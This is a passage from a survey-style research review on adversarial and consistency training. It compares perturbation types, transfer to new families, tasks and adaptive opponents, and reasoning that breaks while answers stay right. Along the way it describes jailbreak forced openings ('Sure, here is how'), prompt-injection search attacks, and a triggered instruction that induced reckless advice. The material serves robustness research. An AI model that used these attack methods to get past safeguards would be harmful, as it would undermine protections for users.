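Self-play takes about four times as much computation as GRPO, rather than three, because the opponent has to write hints and the hints lengthen the prompts. Discarding groups that give no training signal saves their backward passes but not the computation used to generate them. WARDEN's reweighting adds almost no computation to an embedding search because it uses losses that the program has already computed.

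The table's figures for methods that generate text are probably too low. Generating text one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than processing a finished text, and the table leaves out the models that propose and judge the changes in a text search. Chen and colleagues' run on 19,157 examples took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. It took about 0.23 seconds per response, compared with 0.035 in the table, partly because responses could be up to 1,536 tokens long.

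Reusing saved perturbations means later training runs need much less computation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections they had found for Llama in 56 GPU-hours, a fifth of the time Llama took, although Qwen is more than three times as large. With the SecPO loss, the 800-attempt search succeeded against Qwen 13.3% of the time, close to Llama's 12.3%. With DPO, it succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen and 29.2% against Llama, so saved attacks may be a weaker substitute for new ones when the loss is less suitable.

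These differences make it easy to credit an opponent with gains that come from extra computation. In the hypothetical run, the budget for one pass of self-play would cover four passes of GRPO through the same problems, so a comparison with equal numbers of updates would favour self-play. Matching attempts is fairer but leaves out the hints and the longer prompts, and matching GPU-hours depends on how well each program uses the hardware. The earlier comparison of Seirênes with 24-attempt DAPO matched both attempts and hours.

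Training can still use less computation than a remedy that runs on every question. Answering eight rewordings and taking a vote adds seven responses per question, or 3,500 units at the lengths assumed here. In the table, the extra computation for self-play over GRPO equals what voting adds over about 1.35 million questions. Beyond that number, self-play uses less computation than voting, provided it makes answers as stable.

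## Why does stability against one kind of change not imply stability against another?

Adversarial training controls a model's output only at inputs that the inner search can reach. The min-max loss has no term for any other input, so two models with the same training loss can behave very differently outside that set. A stronger version of the same attack can produce such inputs. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 1/255 per pixel was 86.8% accurate under attack at that budget and 20.5% accurate at 8/255. Training at 8/255 raised the accuracy at 8/255 to 43.1%. The network trained at 8/255 was also 80.3% accurate at 1/255, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows. With two different kinds of change, each usually allows inputs that the other does not, so training on one does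 not fully cover the other.

### Two distances, two classifiers

Suppose an input has 101 features. In the positive class, the first feature is 1 and the other 100 are 0.3 each. In the negative class, every sign is reversed. One classifier uses only the first feature, and another sums the other 100, giving a score of 30 for the positive class.

How much change each classifier tolerates depends on how the budget measures it. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one feature, so the attacker may change every feature by that much at once. The $\ell_2$ distance is the total length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. The $\ell_1$ distance is the plain sum of the changes. For a linear score $w\cdot x$, the smallest changes that bring the score to zero are

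$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\sum_i |w_i|}\;(\ell_\infty),\qquad \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\;(\ell_2),\qquad \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\max_i |w_i|}\;(\ell_1).$$

| Classifier | $\ell_\infty$ tolerance | $\ell_2$ tolerance | $\ell_1$ tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the other 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Weight 40 on the first feature, 1 on each of the others | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.75 |

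To defeat the sum, an attacker must subtract 0.3 from each of 100 features. This change is small in $\ell_\infty$, but its $\ell_2$ length is $\sqrt{100\times 0.3^2}=3$. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 therefore favours the first feature, while training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 favours the sum. The mixture in the last row is a compromise that does worse than the better classifier on each measure.

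No classifier, linear or not, can withstand both of those budgets. Lowering every feature of the positive example by 0.5 produces an input whose first feature is 0.5 and whose other features are all −0.2. Raising the first feature of the negative example by 1.5 and each of the others by 0.1, a change of length 1.80, produces the same input. The classifier can assign this input only one class, so it misclassifies the changed version of one of the two examples.

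### When the conflict is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a theorem about this kind of conflict in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They used the data that Tsipras and colleagues had constructed. In the earlier example, that data had one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, and each weak feature had a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label.

As before, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can make the weak features look like those of the opposite class. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can move the average of the weak ones by only 0.0002. Now let the $\ell_\infty$ attacker start from positive examples and the $\ell_1$ attacker from negative ones. Both end up with a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class, and the two sets of inputs have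 exactly the same distribution. If a classifier calls a share $q$ of them positive, it is right on $q$ of the first set and $1-q$ of the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so for every classifier

$$\text{accuracy under }\ell_\infty\text{ attack}+\text{accuracy under }\ell_1\text{ attack}\le 1.$$

Average accuracy over the two attacks is then at most 50%, which is no better than always answering "positive". A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second, while one that uses only the average of the weak features gets 0.13% and 99.86%.

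A second theorem compares $\ell_\infty$ changes with small rotations and shifts of an image. If the features form a grid, a shift of up to three pixels can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to tell apart from the weak ones. The average error is again at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data. Their proof also depends on attackers who can make examples with different labels look identical, which two meaning-preserving perturbations cannot do. If renaming Maya and mentioning the short pencils both leave the correct answer at 38, neither can produce a text whose correct answer is 44. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that withstands both, although limited data or a limited model might still force a trade-off between them. When training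 on new names fails to help with irrelevant sentences, the more likely reason is that the search never included such sentences.

### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to widen the search. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing so: training on the adversarial examples from every attack, and training only on whichever example had the highest loss. These are their results on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

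| Attacks used in training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Right under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| $\ell_1$ | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, every example | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, worst example | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

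Training against one attack gave little protection against some of the others. Training against all three gave about 50% accuracy, although separate networks reached at least 71.8% on each attack. If training against the three attacks did not conflict and the errors overlapped fully, a single network could have reached 71.8% on all three together.

Gradient masking, in which gradients fail to guide a search toward harmful changes, explains part of the shortfall. The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ version of PGD, more than the network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks did. A search without gradients reduced it to 14.0%. The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, the largest pixel change allowed in training. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which ones to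 push past 0.3. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ searches used in their training kept missing harmful changes.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. Networks trained separately for each attack reached 71.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% against $\ell_1$ attacks, and the best jointly trained network classified 61.1% of images correctly under both. All the joint networks fitted their training data perfectly, which suggests that they partly memorized it because they lacked features that withstand both attacks.

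Training against two kinds of change separately doesn't cover their combinations. A prompt can contain both a typo and an irrelevant sentence, and an image can be slightly rotated while every pixel is also slightly changed. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker divide its budget between rotation and pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes did less harm, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. That fits the linear case, where a mixture moves the score by a weighted average of the effects each change would have at full strength, so it can't do more harm than the worse change alone.

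### Transfer between families in image models

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of training carry over best, using 32 attacks (five types at many strengths) on 100 classes from the photo collection ImageNet. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend the image as if it were printed on rubber, raised accuracy against such distortions and lowered it against every other type. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, $\ell_2$ training did slightly worse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and better against everything else. The comparison depends on the strengths tested, and Kang and colleagues showed that deliberately choosing a narrow range could make some attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

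Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling ordinary changes to an image. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted an adversarial attack and six natural changes, including blur, noise and a dark ring over part of the image, until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. After adversarial training, the natural changes typically lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and in some cases by twice that. Training on natural changes, by contrast, removed most or all of the accuracy loss from the adversarial attack.

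However, an attack that lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points is very weak. Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$ attacks reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to zero, so the recovery may not extend to attacks of that strength. An earlier study found that adversarial training neither helped nor hurt with natural changes, and Gulshad and colleagues attribute their different result to having adjusted the strengths. They also found training on random elastic distortions to be among the most helpful kinds, whereas Kang and colleagues found that elastic training did harm. Kang and colleagues searched for the most damaging distortion and saw the harm only at high strengths, which may explain the disagreement.

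Researchers have since made modest progress on withstanding several attacks together. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, observed that a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks loses much of that robustness after a single pass of fine-tuning on $\ell_1$ attacks. They added a loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the two perturbed versions of an image, applied where the network still classifies the $\ell_\infty$ version correctly. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained from scratch this way classified 44.6% of images correctly under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together. Training on the worst example, as Tramèr and Boneh had done, gave 44.0%, and the difference is within the variation between runs. RAMP's best result, 53.3%, came from a far larger network with extra training data, on which an older method already reached 51.6%. *S2O* (2026) has since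 improved on RAMP at two other choices of perturbation budget by adding another penalty.

Training on more types of attack also helped somewhat against unseen types. Jiang and Singh tested six of these, including artificial fog and snow. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks withstood all six on 19.1% of images, compared with 26.1% for RAMP.

Pretrained networks give more encouraging results and are closer to language models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained image networks with two adversarial losses, using only $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On two of six datasets, the best combination of network and loss was more than 80% accurate on clean images, under each of the three kinds of attack, and under common corruptions such as blur. These figures are the best of 80 combinations, so a typical choice would do worse. Still, they show that training on one family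 of changes can be enough for stability against others when the network already has suitable features and the task is easy.

### A bound for changes nobody anticipated

*Position* (2024) notes that there is little theory on when robustness should extend to unforeseen attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) offers a partial answer. Let $S(x)$ be the perturbed versions of $x$ that training covers and $T(x)$ those that an attacker can use later, and let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case losses over each set. If $S$ contains $T$, the attacker is foreseen and $L_T$ cannot exceed $L_S$. If $T$ contains all of $S$ and more, the attacker is unforeseen and $L_T$ is at least as large as $L_S$, so the aim is to limit the difference.

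The bound splits the network into a part $h$ that computes features and a part $g$ that classifies them. The variation of $h$ over a set of perturbations $N$ is the largest distance between the features of any two perturbed versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

If $g$ magnifies differences by at most a factor $\sigma$, and the loss magnifies them by at most $\rho$, then

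$$L_T-L_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The worst input in $S$ and the worst input in $T$ both lie in $T$, so their features differ by no more than the variation over $T$. The two factors limit how much that difference can raise the loss.

A developer who does not know $T$ cannot calculate $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, with $s(0)=0$, such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every network that training might produce. Reducing the variation over the known set $S$ then lowers the bound on the variation over the unknown set $T$. They prove that such a function exists when the features are linear and the attacks use distances like those above. For example, doubling an $\ell_2$ budget doubles the variation of linear features.

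The assumption is much harder to satisfy with text. Suppose $S$ only renames characters, and $T$ also allows irrelevant sentences. A flexible network could compute identical features for Maya and Ingrid but very different ones when a sentence about the short pencils is added. Its features would then vary over $T$ but not over $S$, so no expansion function could bound the variation over $T$. A guarantee would require some property of the network that links how it responds to names with how it responds to added sentences.

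The bound suggests adding the variation over $S$ to the training loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2.$$

Virtual adversarial training and TRADES compare a perturbed input with the original, whereas this penalty searches for the two perturbed versions that lie furthest apart. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255, then let the attacker choose between that attack and a new one:

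| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Training attack only | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ with budget 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| $\ell_2$ with budget 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Small spatial distortions | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these and changes of colour | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against spatial distortions and not at all against $\ell_2$ attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. When training used $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under spatial distortions from 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points. The comparison network used the same training budget and kept its higher clean accuracy. A larger budget can also improve protection against stronger attacks while lowering clean accuracy, so comparing networks at equal clean accuracy would show more clearly what the penalty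 adds.

Dai and colleagues also measured variation in hundreds of saved networks. When they plotted variation over the larger set of perturbations against variation over the set used in training, the points stayed below a fairly shallow straight line, as an expansion function would require. They tested only a few pairs of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ sets, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that nobody has proved an expansion function exists for neural networks.

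Their experiments use only images, and no published work appears to apply the method to text. Activation consistency training, described earlier, also pulls a model's internal states together, but it compares a fixed pair of prompts instead of searching for the two that differ most. Penalties designed for text tend to protect against only one family of changes. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out that giving synonyms similar embeddings protects against synonym replacement but not against changed characters or sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists more general penalties, which limit how sharply the loss or output responds to changes in the embeddings. These need less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

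*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on a few kinds of text edit, and the filter's robustness also carried over better within a family of edits than across families. It came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full range when tested on similar but unseen edits, but fell 19.8 points short on homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes.

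## How far does the trained stability reach in language models?

The spam filter's small loss on familiar kinds of edit and its large loss on a new kind answer different questions. Tests of language models often mix these questions, so it helps to separate four levels of transfer. Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic problems with changed names:

| Level | Example of a test |
|---|---|
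| New instance of a known family | Maya becomes Tomás, a name that was not in the training data |
| New family | Someone adds a sentence about short pencils |
| New task | The names change in a question about a contract |
| Adaptive opponent | After training, a program tries thousands of names until the answer changes |

One test can involve several levels at once, and the strength of a change is separate from its level. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades the changes within each perturbation family by severity, for example by how much padding they add to the prompt. If training adds one irrelevant sentence and a test adds twenty, the test uses the same family at a higher severity.

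### New instances of a known family

Training works best at this level, and Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Like Irpan and colleagues, they train models to respond to a disturbed prompt as they do to the clean one, and they compare two further internal quantities.

The first is attention. For each token, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, which determines how much information it takes from each. Attention consistency training minimizes

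$$\frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{l,h,t}\mathrm{JS}\big(A_{l,h,t},\tilde A_{l,h,t}\big),$$

where $A$ and $\tilde A$ are the weights under the clean and disturbed prompts, for $L$ layers, $H$ heads and the $n$ tokens that both prompts share. In the pencil problem, this loss would discourage the tokens of the final question from drawing on the sentence about the short pencils.

The second quantity comes from the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which expand each token's vector into a longer list of features and then compress it again. MLP consistency training minimizes the average of $1-\cos(h,\tilde h)$, where $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the expanded lists. The feed-forward weights stay fixed, so training can only change what the attention layers pass to the feed-forward layers.

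Gautam and colleagues trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer. On held-out questions of the same kind, an average of 2% of the original bias remained after attention training, 4% after activation training, 19% after MLP training and 78% after output training.

Output training did better when the added text affected the whole response. In one test, the prompt contained 32 harmless facts about a historical or fictional figure, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answered as if it were that figure more than 90% of the time. After the researchers trained it on 200 examples about Hitler, mixed with ordinary instructions, it adopted none of the 44 personas tested, 43 of which were not in those examples. Training on Gandhi instead gave the same result.

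Another test used models that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports when a particular instruction came before the conversation. With that instruction, 29% to 40% of their responses were harmful. Training each model on fewer than 200 of the responses it gave without the instruction brought the rate close to zero. When the instruction was reworded in ways not included in training, the models gave harmful responses at most 3% of the time.

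Training on internal states fails completely against a forced opening, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here is how". The forced opening raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points, and training on outputs removed the effect. A token's internal state depends only on the text up to that token. The forced opening comes after the prompt, so the prompt's internal states are the same with or without it, and training on them has no difference to reduce.

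Success at this level also depends on the model. Attention training cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B.

Training against sycophancy or jailbreaks hardly changed benchmark scores. Average accuracy on three benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy moved by at most 1.3 points in any model. For the two Gemma models, the average was the same to three decimals after all eight training runs. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the test may have run without the trained weights. Training against other threats sometimes lowered scores more. Activation training against forced openings lowered Llama's MMLU score from 59.4% to 50.6%, while output training lowered it only to 58.6%.

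### A new family

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested the second level on programming problems. They fine-tuned five code models on about 30,000 programming instructions and changed the instructions in three ways. Character noise added typos, swapped letters and changed capitals. Word noise substituted synonyms and altered word endings. Sentence noise changed the tense, or translated the sentence into another language and back.

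For one of the models, StarCoderBase-1B, they tested each kind of training on each kind of noise. The table shows the share of problems for which the generated program passed its tests:

| Noise in training | Clean problems | Character noise | Word noise | Sentence noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning without noise | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
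| Characters | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Words | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentences | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Compared with fine-tuning without noise, training on character noise raised accuracy by 1.3 points on character noise but lowered it by 3.2 on word noise and 2.3 on sentence noise. Training on word noise lowered accuracy even on word noise. Training on sentence noise raised accuracy on sentence noise and, slightly, on character noise. Only training on the mixture did not lower accuracy on any of the three, and its one clear gain was on character noise. The test has 161 problems, so one point is fewer than two problems, and the smaller differences mean little.

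Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they measure robustness by the relative loss of accuracy. Under word noise, the accuracy of the model trained on word noise falls from 17.1% to 16.5%, a relative loss of 3.5%. The accuracy of the model trained without noise falls from 21.3% to 18.4%, a relative loss of 13.6%. By this measure, the first model looks almost four times as robust, although it solves fewer problems with or without the noise.

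Averages over all the models, one of which the researchers trained in two numerical formats, show how little the noise contributed:

| Training | Clean problems | Mixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning without noise | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuning with mixed noise | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning with noise raised accuracy on noisy problems by 20.6 points, but fine-tuning without noise raised it by 20.1. Adding noise therefore gained only half a point on noisy problems, and it lowered accuracy on clean problems by one point. Without the comparison to noise-free fine-tuning, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the noise.

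The same question arises for GASP. It trained a model only on corrupted chains of thought, but the model also became much more stable on reworded problems, a family of changes not used in training. The tests described earlier do not show how much of this improvement would have come from further reinforcement learning on undisturbed chains.

In the sycophancy experiments, the effect of training faded sharply between families. Attention training removed 98% of the bias on the kind of cue it trained on. Gautam and colleagues then used a separate set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, on subjects such as politics and philosophy, where a rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy. On these questions, the average sycophancy rate fell only from 90% to 84%.

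### Does transfer follow the correct response?

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B against one threat at a time and tested it on four. The sycophancy column gives the bias relative to the untrained model. Frustration is a judge model's average rating, from 0 to 10, of the distress in the responses while a user rejected 20 answers in a row. The last column shows how much a forced opening raised compliance.

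| Trained against | Sycophancy | Harmful compliance | Frustration | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP target) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (output target) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (output target) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that training against one threat transfers to another when both call for the same response and backfires when they call for opposite ones. Sycophancy and jailbreaks both require the model to resist a misleading context, so training against jailbreaks cut the sycophancy measure from 1.00 to 0.42. Training against frustration raised harmful compliance from 0.49 to 0.87, by their account because it teaches the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

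That last result may be reversed. The paper's appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would make the change a large improvement. The appendix also reports that ordinary instruction tuning raised refusals to 0.65, and the introduction treats the scores on this test as refusals too.

The other cells fit the explanation only loosely. Training against jailbreaks did not reduce harmful compliance, so its effects on the other threats did not come from better resistance to jailbreaks. The rise in frustration to 5.91 probably comes from the MLP method itself, because MLP training against frustration gave almost the same score, 5.87. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered frustration to 3.20, which could account for part of the fall to 0.81.

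The sycophancy column may also mix two scales. Elsewhere in the paper, MLP training lowers this model's bias from 0.267 to 0.039, a ratio of 0.15 rather than the column's 0.04. If 0.42 were also unscaled, it would be an increase from 0.267.

A test of the frustration-trained model on persona facts gives better support for the explanation. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with a user who pushes back, and treated facts placed after the question as an instruction to play the role.

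### New tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) provide the most controlled test of the third level in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on 48 datasets covering tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or which noun a pronoun refers to. Each dataset comes with several templates that present the same example in different words and layouts, so the models were tested on new templates as well as new tasks.

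The researchers compared four ways of arranging the training data. The simplest uses one template per dataset. The other three use all the templates, but one shuffles them together, one puts every version of an example in the same batch, and one uses only one template in each batch. The researchers also tested PPCL, which penalizes differences between output distributions, and CoIN, which pulls the internal states of paraphrases together. The table gives the average score over all templates, then the score with the worst template for each dataset. Scores measure overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

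| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 |
| All versions in one batch | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 |
| One template per batch | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 |
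| PPCL | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 |
| CoIN | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 |

Varied templates helped three of the four models. With one template per batch, the worst-template score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.210 to 0.363. Longer training explains little of this gain, because five passes through the data with a single template reached only 0.242. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose worst-template score was higher after training on a single template than after any other method except CoIN.

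Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either using one template per batch or simply shuffling the templates. In a thesis that uses the same models and datasets, Sadrieh prefers shuffling, so the order of the templates probably matters less than their variety. Sadrieh also found that each additional template helped less than the one before, and that the best single template for one model was often not the best for another.

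Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst scores was still 57% of the average score after training on a single template, and 40% to 47% after training with the other methods. These percentages are calculated from the reported scores.

### Why the added losses did not carry over

PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than varied templates alone. To find out why, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantities the two methods are meant to improve.

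PPCL penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs for different templates. On new examples from the training tasks, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 0.109 after training on one template, 0.032 after shuffled training and 0.024 with PPCL. The penalty therefore reduced divergence, but shuffled training alone achieved most of the reduction. The improvement did not carry over to the new tasks, where the divergence was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.070 after training on one template. On the Qwen models, PPCL did not produce the lowest divergence even on the training tasks.

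CoIN failed in another way, because its improvement carried over to new tasks only when the correct answer was attached to the prompt, as in training, and the model does not have that answer when it begins to write. The researchers measured how much more similar the internal states were for two versions of one example than for different examples. With the answer attached, this difference was 0.78 on the new tasks for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with less than 0.02 for every other method. At the end of the prompt alone, where the model begins to write, it was 0.21 with CoIN and 0.26 with one template per batch.

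The researchers also computed a separate gradient for each template. Gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the trainable parameters in Llama 3.2 1B and 64% in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that putting all versions of an example in one batch makes these opposing updates cancel out.

The percentages sound more dramatic than they are, because a single dissenting template is enough for a parameter to count. The datasets have about six templates each. If the signs were random, six templates would conflict on

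$$1-2\left(\tfrac12\right)^6 = 97\%$$

of the parameters, so they agree much more than chance would predict. The average cosine similarity between two templates' gradients is about 0.54. For six gradients of equal length, this means that averaging shortens the update by

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1+5\times 0.54}{6}} = 21\%,$$

close to the measured 18% to 20%. What cancels is the part on which the templates differ, and losing it could even be useful when the aim is a response that does not depend on the template.

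Sadrieh's thesis tests the explanation by removing the conflict between gradients from different templates. For each parameter, the method finds the direction shared by most templates' gradients and averages only the gradients that point that way. This roughly halved the variation between templates on individual examples in the two small models, but brought no such advantage in the two larger ones, where training changed only small added matrices. It also did not reliably improve the worst-template scores. Conflicting updates may therefore explain some of the inconsistency on individual examples, but not why some templates work badly across a whole dataset.

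The study tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters and only one method from each category of added loss. Most answers were short choices from a fixed list, so the results do not show how training affects a long chain of thought. The researchers tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper, so better tuning might narrow the differences.

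Some results on new tasks are more encouraging. Seirênes trained only on mathematics but roughly halved the harm from distracting text on general-knowledge questions. In robotics, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that lost about 12 points under one set of unfamiliar perturbations, while a model trained on demonstrations lost 43.6. However, the demonstration-trained model did better on a test with reworded instructions. Both cases involve reinforcement learning, which may build more general skill than fine-tuning on fixed answers, but neither experiment isolates that cause. By contrast, Liu and colleagues saw a marked drop in performance when they applied their Python-focused approach to Java and C++.

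### An opponent that adapts

None of these studies let an opponent search for new failures after training, but the prompt-injection experiments described earlier did. Chen and colleagues trained a model on fixed text, and it resisted nearly all fixed attacks but few of those found by a new search. Shah and colleagues saw a similar weakness in output training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik's worst-template score is a small step towards such a test, since it is measured on the least favourable of 5 to 15 templates, chosen after training. An opponent who added wordings to that list could only lower the score, so the 0.363 that Llama 3.2 1B reached with one template per batch is an upper bound on its score under a wider search.

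## Can a model become consistent and still be wrong?

The imaginary Model C answers 58 to every version of the pencil problem, so no search over wordings would change its answer. A consistency score cannot distinguish it from Model A, which always answers 38. Training for consistency can produce errors like Model C's by stabilizing an answer while the reasoning stays unsound, teaching a model to ignore changes that matter, or reinforcing a fault the model already had.

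### Right answers with broken reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for perturbations that leave a correct answer in place but break the explanation. Their method, MATCHA, has the model write its answer first and its chain of thought afterwards. It then looks for a change to the question that maximizes

$$L_c-\lambda L_a .$$

$L_c$ measures how far the change moves the model's predictions in the chain of thought, $L_a$ measures the same for the text up to and including the answer, and $\lambda$ adjusts for the different lengths of the two parts. In the pencil problem, a successful change would keep "The answer is 38" but make the model continue with "48 − 5 − 10 = 33".

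One version of the search inserts random tokens, equal to a fifth of the question's length, and uses gradients to find more disruptive ones. A second model rejects replacements that change the question's meaning. The other version leaves the text alone and shifts its embeddings. The table shows what happened to problems that five open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had answered correctly. The figures are averages over the models:

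| Task | Change | Answer and reasoning right | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (one-step arithmetic) | Tokens | 55.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% |
| GSM8K (several steps) | Tokens | 28.4% | 11.6% | 60.0% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | Tokens | 58.8% | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| SingleEq | Embeddings | 41.3% | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K | Embeddings | 53.2% | 10.1% | 36.7% |
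| StrategyQA | Embeddings | 41.3% | 18.3% | 40.4% |

Right answers with wrong reasoning were more common on multi-step and commonsense questions than on one-step arithmetic. The tasks are not strictly comparable, because StrategyQA had six times the embedding budget of GSM8K and its yes-or-no answers are easier to get right by luck. In every row, the search made the answer wrong more often than it made only the reasoning wrong.

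Much of the effect occurs without a search. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, random insertions produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA. Some insertions also make the question itself confusing. In one example, the fragment "amps-bal" appears in a list of people who own balloons, and the model counts it as another person.

The main objection is that in MATCHA the model answers before it explains, so the explanation cannot affect the answer. Reasoning models normally write the chain of thought first, and a wrong step often leads to a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues put the answer first to study the explanation separately, which means their results apply to justifications written after the answer.

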